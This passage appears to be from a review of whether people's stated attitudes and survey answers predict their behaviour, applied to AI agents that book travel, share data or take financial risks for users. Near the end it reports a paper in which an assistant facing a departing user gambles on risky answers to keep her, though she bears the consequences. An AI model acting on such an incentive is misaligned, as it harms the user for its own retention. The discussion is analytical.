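So a survey about AI might predict well how many of a hundred tasks the traveller will hand over in a year, but poorly whether the next flight will be one of them. A company that wants to know how many people will use its agent cares about the total. But the agent has to decide about one payment or one disclosure at a time, and being right about the other 99 tasks doesn't make up for sending her medical records to the wrong company.

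### When attitudes predict better

Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker's did. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) combined 88 studies that had measured attitudes before behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. If attitudes and behaviour were each split evenly, that would mean 69 correct predictions in 100. Eight of the studies had compared specific with general attitudes while keeping other things the same. In those, the average correlation was 0.54 for attitudes toward the act itself and 0.13 for general ones, so the pill study was not an isolated result.

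Kraus also found stronger correlations when people were certain of their attitudes, when the attitudes were stable and came easily to mind, and when people had direct experience of the thing in question. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006), a meta-analysis by Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín, covered 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.5 between attitudes and behaviour. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when participants had direct experience and had reported their attitudes often, apparently because both made the attitudes easier to recall. The correlation was also stronger when participants were confident and had based their attitudes on information relevant to the behaviour. Attitudes formed after hearing only one side of an issue predicted behaviour better too, because they were more stable than those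 formed after hearing both.

This is discouraging for surveys about AI agents, because most respondents have never used one and much of what they have read weighs convenience against risk. The attitude of someone who has let an agent book ten trips is probably a better guide to whether she will let one book her eleventh. These experiments predate AI agents, so it would be better to test this directly.

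### Attitudes to AI and nine everyday tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to testing this in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Early in the survey, participants rated their overall attitude toward AI on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Each then judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as booking travel, keeping a journal or cancelling unused subscriptions. They said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4), and how much they trusted an AI agent to complete it.

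Wheeler and colleagues put these answers into one statistical model, along with privacy concerns, expected savings, demographics and several other factors. The model estimates how much desired automation changes with each predictor when the others stay the same. One more point of trust was associated with 0.473 more points of desired automation, while one more point of general attitude was associated with 0.028 more, which was not significantly different from zero.

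For two people who differ only in that one feels very negative about AI and the other very positive, the predicted difference in their answers is 0.11 points on the five-point automation scale. If they instead differed only in their trust in the agent for that task, one having the lowest level and the other the highest, the predicted difference would be 1.89 points. The estimate for general attitude is uncertain, but even at the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.10, the first difference would be only 0.4 points.

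General attitude to AI could matter a great deal despite its small coefficient. Someone who likes AI will probably trust it with more tasks, and a model that holds trust constant leaves out that part of the effect. If, hypothetically, each extra point of general attitude raised trust by half a point, general attitude would add about 0.24 points of desired automation through trust (0.5 × 0.473), more than eight times the 0.028 points it adds directly. The small coefficient means that general attitude adds little to an agent's prediction when the user's trust in it for the task is already known. General attitude might still improve the prediction when that trust is unknown.

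General attitude was also at a disadvantage because each person gave only one answer about it but nine about trust, and those nine could vary along with what she wanted. A single answer can't explain why she would hand over her travel bookings but keep her journal to herself. At best it could predict how much she wanted automated on average, as attitudes to the environment predicted the total of 14 acts.

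Trust may also seem a stronger predictor than it is, because both questions were about the same task, came a few minutes apart and used similar five-point scales. Few people would hand over all of a task after saying that they didn't trust the agent to do it, so some of the association may come from people trying to be consistent. LaPiere compared survey answers with actual service at hotels, but no one in this study delegated anything, and people's predictions about their own use of AI can differ from what they go on to do.

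Participants also tended to favour AI. Of the sample, 62% had a positive or very positive attitude toward it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, and 54% used language models daily or more often. Attitudes varied less because there were few sceptics, and a sample with more people who dislike AI might show a larger effect.

Privacy concern is harder to explain with the compatibility principle. Participants reported it separately for every task, but its coefficient was only 0.003. One explanation is that the questions and the outcome concerned the same task but not the same action. The questions measured worry about third parties getting participants' data or the AI inferring sensitive things about them, while the outcome was how much of the work they wanted the AI to do. A user can worry about both and still want the AI to do the whole job, perhaps because she thinks a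 human assistant would see the same data.

Prior use of AI for the same task did predict wanting more of it automated (by 0.164 points), as did expecting to save money (0.074 per point). The first result fits the earlier research on direct experience only loosely, because people who already wanted a task automated may have been more likely to try AI for it.

The amount of automation people wanted varied a lot by task. The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning (2.26), household tasks (2.09), personal finance (2.07), work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative projects (1.93). Mental health was lowest at 1.51, which was 0.89 points below travel. For mental health tasks, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel. An agent could therefore learn more from the type of task than from asking its user how she felt about AI.

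Averages still hide disagreement within an area. For personal finance, 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount". An agent that gave every user the average would do about half of the work, which would annoy both groups. The areas were also fairly broad. Travel, for example, included packing lists and lost luggage as well as booking flights. The 45 tasks averaged fewer than 60 judgements each, too few to compare tasks reliably.

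Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Potinteu, Renftle and Said (2023) in which people's evaluations of a particular context predicted their intentions to use AI better than their general attitudes did. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected this result, though intentions, like attitudes, are self-reported.

### Privacy attitudes and data sharing

PrivacySIM tested how well language models could predict 1,000 people's answers to questions about sharing data. The results give some idea of what stated attitudes add to other information. The models were right 35.3% of the time on average with no information about a person, and 38.6% of the time when given the person's privacy attitudes and past experience of AI.

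Attitudes account for only part of those three points. Flemings and Annavaram also gave the models each kind of information separately, and many did slightly worse with attitudes alone than with experience alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.1% with neither, 38.6% with attitudes, 39.3% with experience and 40.3% with both. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with attitudes (38.0%) than with experience (37.8%), and scored 39.0% with both. For these two models, adding attitudes to experience improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

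Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the *privacy paradox*, the tendency of people who say they care about privacy to share their data anyway. But under the compatibility principle, this need not be a paradox unless the attitude they expressed was about that specific disclosure. A person can agree that companies collect too much information and still not mind telling a chatbot about her job, just as a woman can favour birth control and not take the pill.

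One of the five studies behind the test supports this reading. Tran and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether it would be appropriate to share their conversations with various organisations for various purposes. According to Flemings and Annavaram's summary, the answers depended heavily on who would receive the conversations and why, while general privacy attitudes predicted them only weakly. This result comes from the participants' own answers, so a language model's poor judgement can't explain it.

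The method could explain some of the other results. The models received no examples of people's decisions, so they had to guess how attitudes relate to disclosures. A program trained on such examples might make more accurate predictions from the same attitudes. The researchers also defined "attitude" loosely. In the study of chatbots in group chats, it covered people's beliefs about which messages a chatbot could read, and someone can know that a chatbot can read a message without minding.

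The information was also much more useful for one group than the average suggests. Among people with strong privacy concerns and moderate experience of AI, it raised accuracy from 33.9% to 42.4%, averaged over four models. For people with weak concerns and a lot of experience, accuracy rose only from 35.4% to 36.5%. Without personal information, the models tended to make predictions that fit an average person, so they were least accurate for the people most worried about privacy, which left the most room for improvement. If an agent asks users one general question about privacy, the answer may therefore help it most with those who say they care a great deal.

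### What people ask of AI and which replies they prefer

Researchers can also compare people's survey answers about AI with their reactions to real AI replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people in many countries how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in a language model. Participants then wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four models, and continued talking to the one they had rated highest. After each conversation, they rated how well that model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

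Participants' ratings of a reply's qualities were closely related to their reasons for choosing it, but both correlated only weakly with what they had said was important in the survey. Someone who rated creativity highly in general was not much more likely to say they chose a reply for its creativity.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task could account for some of this. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful replies. The average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with people's choices. Those choices also depend on which replies are available. If all four are accurate, someone who cares most about accuracy has to choose between them for some other reason. Their general preference would still be sincere, and it would be useful to an agent that had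 to choose between an accurate answer and a charming but inaccurate one.

People may also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources, some wanted to hear from all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted facts that political correctness might suppress. Two people could therefore give the same survey answer and disagree about whether a particular reply was truthful.

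People can't always recognise what they want, even when they agree on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 in which the AI had made factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The errors were mostly plausible, so these users may have cared about the truth but not noticed them. An agent that learned from their choices would conclude that they liked such replies, while one that followed their request for accuracy would at least have a reason to check the facts.

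In late 2025, 530 of the participants returned for a second experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When shown the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though the share of the group using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The 92% may overstate how stable the preferences were, since agreeing with your own words is easier than writing the same thing again, and 47% made at least some change when given the chance. Still, if stable attitudes predict behaviour better, these should have predicted it fairly well.

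The researchers tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, act as each participant. It received the person's demographics, instructions and description of their own values, then read that person's conversations with four AI models and ranked the models. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants themselves ranked their highest-scored model first only 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o got about a third of the way from chance to that level. Some of this improvement may not have come from the personal information, because some conversations were probably better by almost anyone's standards.

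The four AI models that the participants were judging also differed in what they knew about them. One had a description of the participant in its prompt, either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the person's stated preferences and earlier conversations. Another had learned from the participant's own ratings in the first experiment, a third had learned from everyone's ratings together, and the fourth had no extra training or personal information. After seeing one reply from each, participants chose as follows:

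| What the model had to go on | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| The person's own past ratings | 31.8% |
| Everyone's past ratings | 28.5% |
| Nothing extra | 22.0% |
| A description of the person | 17.7% |

The model with the description came last largely because its replies were shorter, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. The two models trained on ratings did better, as the compatibility principle would suggest, since both their training and the test relied on people's judgments of AI replies. But most of their advantage came from learning what people generally like. Training on the individual's own ratings added only about three percentage points, and after longer conversations Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants ranked the two models first.

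## Questionnaires and choices as measures of risk attitude

Broad questions about risk have predicted people's behavior better than broad questions about AI or privacy. People have also long trusted financial advisers and other professionals to take risks for them, so risk is a good test of whether an agent could act on its user's answers.

A *risk attitude* is a person's tendency to avoid or accept uncertain results. Suppose a tight connection would save the traveller three hours but has a one-in-ten chance of stranding her overnight. Her agent couldn't determine for certain what to book from those odds and how much she hates waiting in airports or being stranded, because people who agree on all of that can still weigh the worst outcome differently.

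### One question about risk

In 2004 a large German household survey asked 22,019 people how willing they were to take risks in general, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very). The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0. Economists tend to distrust such answers because people can call themselves bold without facing any consequences. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) therefore asked another 450 people the same question and then had them choose between a lottery and cash.

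Each participant made up to 20 choices between a 50% chance of €300 and a certain payment, which rose from €0 in the first choice to €190 in the last. One participant in seven was paid the result of one randomly selected choice. The gamble pays €150 on average, so someone who takes the certain payment once it reaches €100 gives up €50 on average to avoid the gamble. About 78% of participants were risk averse, meaning they took a certain payment of less than €150. Participants who had called themselves more willing to take risks held out for larger payments. More than 20 minutes and 85 other questions separated the two measures, so a wish to seem consistent probably doesn't explain the result.

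In the main survey, the general question predicted all four of the behaviours that Dohmen and colleagues studied: holding stocks, taking part in sports, being self-employed and smoking. Another question asked how much of an imaginary €100,000 people would invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. Their answers predicted whether they held stocks, but not whether they smoked or were self-employed.

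The survey also included questions about particular kinds of risk, and the results fit the compatibility principle well. The health question best predicted smoking, and the financial question best predicted holding stocks. An agent that only manages investments should therefore ask about financial risk, while the general question is more useful to an agent that handles many kinds of tasks. Answers about different kinds of risk typically correlated at about 0.5, so many people who take risks when driving are cautious with money.

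These relationships are less helpful for guessing about one person. An increase of one standard deviation in willingness to take career risks went with a 43% higher chance of being self-employed. If 10 in 100 people were self-employed, that increase would raise the number to about 14, so the best guess about any one of them would still be that they are not self-employed. The self-employed may also call themselves risk-takers because they run a business. But that can't fully explain the relationship, because Caliendo and colleagues (2009) found that people who were more willing to take risks were more likely to become entrepreneurs later.

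A recent study was less favourable to general questions. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026), Asp, Abed and Millroth asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. A general measure of risk preference, used alone, predicted how often people took risks overall. It seemed to add nothing once the model included impulsivity, sensation seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor. The general question may still be useful to an agent that asks only one question, as with general attitude to AI in Wheeler and colleagues' model.

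### Choices between lotteries

Economists have more often inferred risk attitudes from choices. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a well-known task by Holt and Laury (2002), in which people make ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. The safer lottery pays more on average when that chance is 40% ($1.76 against $1.60) but less when it is 50% ($1.80 against $1.98), so someone who cared only about the average would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse.

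A task like this gives everyone the same options, whereas counting how often people drive dangerously partly measures who owns a car. But different choice tasks give different results for the same person, which Pedroni and colleagues (2017) called the *risk elicitation puzzle*. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that the tasks did not even rank people in the same order, so the traveller could be among the most cautious participants in one task and the boldest in another.

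Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures, including choice tasks, self-descriptions and reports of how often people took risks. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.20 for measures of the same kind, and between 0.03 and 0.13 for measures of different kinds. Frey and colleagues still found a general factor behind the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that when 109 participants retook the tests six months later, their scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier scores. However, the factor drew on many measures at once, and people won't take 39 tests before letting an agent do a task such as booking a flight.

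Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated the *reliability* of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
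|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choice task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Correlations between different kinds of measures averaged about 0.1 or less. According to a guideline in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, two measures of the same thing should have a correlation of at least 0.5. Self-descriptions did best, but not especially well by this standard.

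### Why a plain question can predict better

Choices for real money sound like better evidence than a number on a scale, but random error can cancel that advantage. If researchers measure the behaviour itself perfectly,

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √reliability,

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the correlation that a measure free of random error would have with the behaviour. Suppose this is 0.4 for both a question and a choice task. With the average reliabilities above, the observed correlation is 0.31 for the question and 0.20 for the task. For a yes/no behaviour with even splits, those figures mean 66 and 60 correct predictions in 100. To do as well as the question, the task would need a true correlation more than one and a half times as high.

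Part of the difference may come from memory. Someone who rates her willingness to take risks can draw on years of decisions about jobs, money and driving, while a lottery task records a few choices in one session. As with Weigel and Newman's 14 acts, chance has less effect on a measure based on more decisions.

People who are confused by the questions can also appear cautious. A person who answered Holt and Laury's ten questions at random would choose the safer lottery five times on average, one more than someone who cared only about the average payment. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that the relationship between cognitive abilities, such as numeracy, and apparent risk tolerance varied greatly from one choice task to another. Some tasks may therefore partly measure how well people handle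 the numbers.

Random error probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. Correcting for error in both measures raises an observed correlation of 0.1 between a self-description and a choice task to only about 0.26 (0.1 / √(0.61 × 0.25)), so the two seem to measure largely different things. The same correction raises the correlation between two choice tasks from 0.20 to 0.80, which would mean that most of their disagreement was error. But these are rough averages over many measures, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

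A lottery task also measures the wrong kind of choice if the agent's job is to book flights. For about half of Ellis and Huang's subjects, past lottery choices conveyed preferences to an AI agent better than written instructions did, but the agent was predicting more lottery choices. Bagaïni and colleagues caution that few studies have tested how well any of these measures predict what people later do.

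### From a questionnaire to a decision

A financial adviser normally asks how much risk a client will accept before recommending investments, and the answer often leads to a choice from a short menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of the brokerage Charles Schwab's conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. In a hypothetical calculation, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew by 2014 to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. Their largest losses during that period were 14% and 44%, respectively. No portfolio held only stocks or only bonds, so the experts who designed the menu also limited how much risk a client could choose.

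A menu lets the client choose an overall level of risk without approving each investment. This can matter because caution about single decisions can defeat a person's larger aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse to play once but agree to play 100 times. Over 100 tosses, the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%, and the average gain is $12,500. If an agent makes hundreds of small decisions a year and applies its user's answer about a single toss to each one, it could leave her much worse off than she would like.

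The report by Clatterbuck and colleagues, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities produced with funding from OpenAI, considers several ways for an agent to learn a user's risk attitude:

- It could imitate her past behaviour, such as her record in a trading app. That is close to what the agent will do for her, but it may not show which alternatives she considered.
- It could follow a description she gives of herself, provided that she knows her own attitude and can put it into words.
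- It could ask her to choose between imagined options and build a model from her answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on this method, because the results depend so heavily on the task.
- It could start from the average for people like her, at the risk of stereotyping her.

One proposal is to start with the 0-to-10 question and sort users into five types. Its example is how early an agent should get someone to the airport for an international flight.

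| Answer | Type | Hours before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 |

The agent would then adjust to the user's behaviour and feedback separately in each area of life, so it would not apply what it learned about her investments to her health. After a bad result, it might tell her that there had been a 20% chance of it and ask whether she still wanted it to take such risks.

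Broad types avoid claiming more precision than the answers have, but even five types may be too many. In the German survey, answers had a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the question has the average reliability of a self-description, the random error in one answer is about 1.5 points (2.4 × √(1 − 0.61)). A user whose typical answer is 5 would then fall outside the default type about a third of the time. The hours in the table are only an illustration. Someone may arrive early because she likes airport lounges, and nothing in the survey suggests that a person who answers 8 wants to arrive two hours ahead.

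### Deferring to reckless users

Even an agent that measured its user's risk attitude perfectly would not have to adopt it. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast *proxy agents*, which copy their users' risk attitudes, with *off-the-shelf tools*, whose risk attitudes the developer sets or limits.

One argument for a proxy is that people may care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Suppose an adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins, leaving her slightly richer. If she was cautious only to protect her money, she has lost nothing, but if she also cares about not gambling, the adviser has deprived her of something she values. By the same reasoning, an agent that always plays safe deprives a bold user of something she values. It would also represent her badly in emails and negotiations, and overruling her for her own good would be paternalistic.

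The case against an agent copying its user's risk attitude is clearest when other people could get hurt. If a user likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, her self-driving car should not do the same. That argument is weak if she wants to bet $50 of her own money. However, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do and owe users some care. They doubt that a developer could responsibly offer a financial agent that might put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, even to clients who wanted one. A human adviser can't stop a client from putting everything into cryptocurrency, but he can refuse to help.

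A cautious user can also lead an agent to act recklessly. If she dreads being late, a car that minimised her risk of lateness might speed. An answer of 0 or 1 to the general question doesn't show whether she is more afraid of missing her flight or of crashing on the way to the airport.

When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, it needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that it assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain can also harm someone. In Schwab's example, the conservative investor ended up with about $500,000 less than the aggressive one. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already a risk-averse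 view.

They favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because the available measures are too crude to copy a user's risk attitude faithfully. They also accept that some users might be happiest with an agent whose attitude differs from their own, so a close match may be the wrong goal for those users.

### What AI models do by default

Later research has looked at how AI models handle risk when they know little about the user. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The models chose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate.

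Five of the nine models chose more cautiously for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human, and Claude Opus 5 treated it as worth 9.1 and 8.0. The other four models, including GPT-5.6, were close to risk neutral whoever would benefit. A user who never mentions risk could therefore get a cautious agent or a neutral one, depending on which model runs it. If people are as risk averse about an agent's decisions as Dohmen and colleagues' participants were about €300, a neutral agent would take too much risk for most of them.

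The models' attitudes also changed with the stakes. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when the stakes were $10 and about 15% when they were $10 million, while GPT-5.6 went from zero to about 8%. Someone who tests an agent with $1,000 may learn little about how it would treat her retirement savings. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found more consistency in some models across navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent, and the research on people gives good reason to take that possibility seriously.

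A model could also guess a user's risk attitude from her age, sex and education. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that in simple tasks, models' guesses about such profiles matched the known differences between groups. But those differences predict individuals' attitudes poorly. In the German survey, women's average willingness to take risks was about a quarter of a standard deviation below men's. An agent that guessed every woman was below the median and every man above it would be right about 55% of the time.

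An agent that knows exactly what its user prefers may still take the wrong risks, because it may not bear the same losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. Once she is about to leave, a disastrous answer is no worse for the assistant than a slightly bad one, since the conversation ends either way. The assistant then has a reason to gamble on an answer that might keep her, even though she would bear the consequences if it went wrong. The paper proves that this kind of conflict can arise, and that changing the agent's rewards can't always prevent it.

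## Do answers about imagined cases hold when the act is real?

A question can name the airline, the date and the fare, but answering it doesn't commit anyone to paying. Suppose an agent asks a traveller how much extra she would pay to avoid a layover next month. She says $54, but when she sees the fares she won't pay more than $40. This gap between her imagined choice and her real one is called hypothetical bias. The compatibility principle can't explain it, because the question described the act closely.

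Economists usually measure this bias by dividing the hypothetical amount by the actual one. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias, and the traveller's ratio is 54/40, or 1.35.

### How large the gap is

Economists compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay because they use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

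That average depends heavily on which studies go into it. Some experiments used an open question for the imagined payment and an auction for the real one, so part of the gap may have come from the difference in method. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only comparisons that used the same method for both, which left 83 from 28 studies. The mean ratio was still 2.60, but the median was 1.35, because a few very large ratios, one of them above 25, pulled up the mean. If the traveller would really pay $40, the median implies an answer of $54 and the mean implies $104.

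The bias also grew with the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who said they would pay $10 would actually pay about $10, while those who said $32.50 would pay about half that. An agent could therefore rely more on its user's word about a $5 seat upgrade than about a $50 one. The model can't be used to predict what someone would pay for a $1,500 fare, because half the hypothetical values in the data were below about $7 and none was much above $300.

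A later analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and put the overstatement at a factor of two. Such estimates are averages for groups, and the ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected ran from 0.76 to 25. In one of the experiments they cite, people paid about as much for pints of strawberries as they had said they would. If an agent halved the amount stated by a user who meant it, the agent would turn down flights she wanted.

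### Causes and remedies

Murphy and colleagues point out that no accepted theory explains hypothetical bias. The most obvious cause is that respondents don't have to pay. Someone who says she would give $50 to protect a forest doesn't have to decide what to go without. She may also want to look generous, to the interviewer or to herself. Or she may answer honestly but be bad at predicting how she will feel when she has to pay.

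Researchers have tried a remedy for each of these. Before asking, they have reminded people of their budgets and read them a warning that respondents tend to exaggerate (a technique known as *cheap talk*). They have also discounted the answers of people who weren't sure. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* reports that discounting unsure answers narrows the gap between imagined and actual purchases. Alfnes, Yue and Jensen propose using people's wish to be consistent across a series of questions.

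The evidence for such remedies is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies that used one, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they changed one variable in their model. They were more confident that bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they named a price. A choice shows people what else they could have, which may remind them of the trade-off.

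The most direct remedy is to give the answer real consequences. Dohmen and colleagues did this with their lotteries. Participants didn't know which choice would determine their payment, so they had a reason to take each one seriously. An agent could easily do the same by asking the traveller how much she would pay to avoid a layover and telling her that her answer will be its limit for the next booking. She would then lose money by exaggerating. She could still misjudge what she will want next month, so the agent would have to let her change the limit.

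### Survey answers and Swiss votes

An agent needs to predict which features of a case matter to someone, as well as how much she will pay. Surveys might identify those features correctly even if they get the amounts wrong. Swiss citizenship referendums provided an unusually good test of this. Until 2003, some municipalities voted on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected them by secret ballot.

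Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recreated these decisions in a survey. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities imaginary applicants who varied in the characteristics listed in the leaflets, such as sex, education and country of origin. Because the researchers knew what voters had read, they could estimate how much each characteristic had affected the real votes and compare that with its effect in the survey.

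Origin mattered most in the referendums. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Voters would not have admitted this if asked directly. Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) reports that 88% of Swiss voters said in a 2008 poll that these decisions should not discriminate by country of origin.

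Each respondent judged applicants on ten screens, in one of five formats. Some read a one-paragraph vignette about each applicant, while others saw the same facts in a table (a *conjoint* design). Applicants appeared one at a time or in pairs, and in one format respondents had to pick one of the two. The researchers later gave this forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

| Format | Average error in effects (percentage points) | Largest error | Correlation with real rejection votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
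|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | n/a |
| Table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | n/a |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Its correlation with the real votes was 0.44, which should be judged against the 0.58 reached by a model fitted to the votes themselves. The single-paragraph format looked most like the leaflet, but respondents who read it showed no clear preference about origin.

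Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who saw two applicants paid more attention. They spent about 60% longer on the decisions, and fewer of them accepted everyone, an easy way to finish a survey quickly. Seeing applicants in pairs may also have made it easier to act on a preference that people would deny, because the two applicants differed in several ways and nobody had to give origin as the reason.

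Wu and colleagues had people judge an assistant's data requests one at a time. The Swiss result suggests that they might have learned more by showing two requests side by side, such as one to send a passport number to an airline and one to send it to a hotel. The choice of respondents matters too. Respondents in the university sample penalized German and Austrian applicants but not Turkish and Yugoslav ones. Developers who test an agent's defaults on their colleagues could likewise get answers that don't reflect what its users want.

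Even the best format predicted that people would reject only 21% of the actual applicants, when they rejected 37%. A developer could therefore use such a survey to learn that the recipient matters more than the type of data, but not what share of requests people would refuse.

The ballots were also secret, so nobody can say whether any particular respondent voted as she answered, and no survey format could change that. The study shows that imagined cases can reveal what matters to a population, but not whether they reveal what matters to one person, which is what an agent needs to know.

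### Five mice and a button

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) did follow individuals from the imagined case to the real one, and its results were much less encouraging. Belgian students first considered ten moral dilemmas like the one in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. For each dilemma, they rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person.

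A week or two later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory and found two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, though only 12 students were certain that it wouldn't. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said whether they would press the button.

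Thirty-four percent of the students who imagined the choice left the button alone, compared with 16% of those who faced it. The earlier ratings predicted what students said they would do, with each extra point on the scale multiplying the odds of pressing by 2.14. Among the students with real mice, each point multiplied the odds by only 1.35, which was not significantly different from no effect. However, students whose ratings showed more approval of sacrificing one to save many pressed sooner and reported less doubt and discomfort.

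Many people have taken this to mean that hypothetical answers don't predict behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the researchers had analysed the two groups separately. One result can be significant and the other not even when the two don't differ significantly, and going by the published figures, the difference here is less than one standard error. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets replied that the real-life group was large enough to detect an effect as strong as the hypothetical one at least 97% of the time. But that group's estimate was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14.

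The ratings were also a poor match for the act because they measured what students thought was morally appropriate when human lives were at stake, while the laboratory experiment measured what they did to mice. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* raises the possibility that strange scenarios make people think in ways they normally wouldn't. Unlike diverting a trolley, an agent's everyday tasks, such as booking a trip, are familiar to most people, so questions about them may produce better answers.

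In a larger follow-up, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether a real, painful shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. This time, answers to the standard dilemmas did predict the choices. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest".

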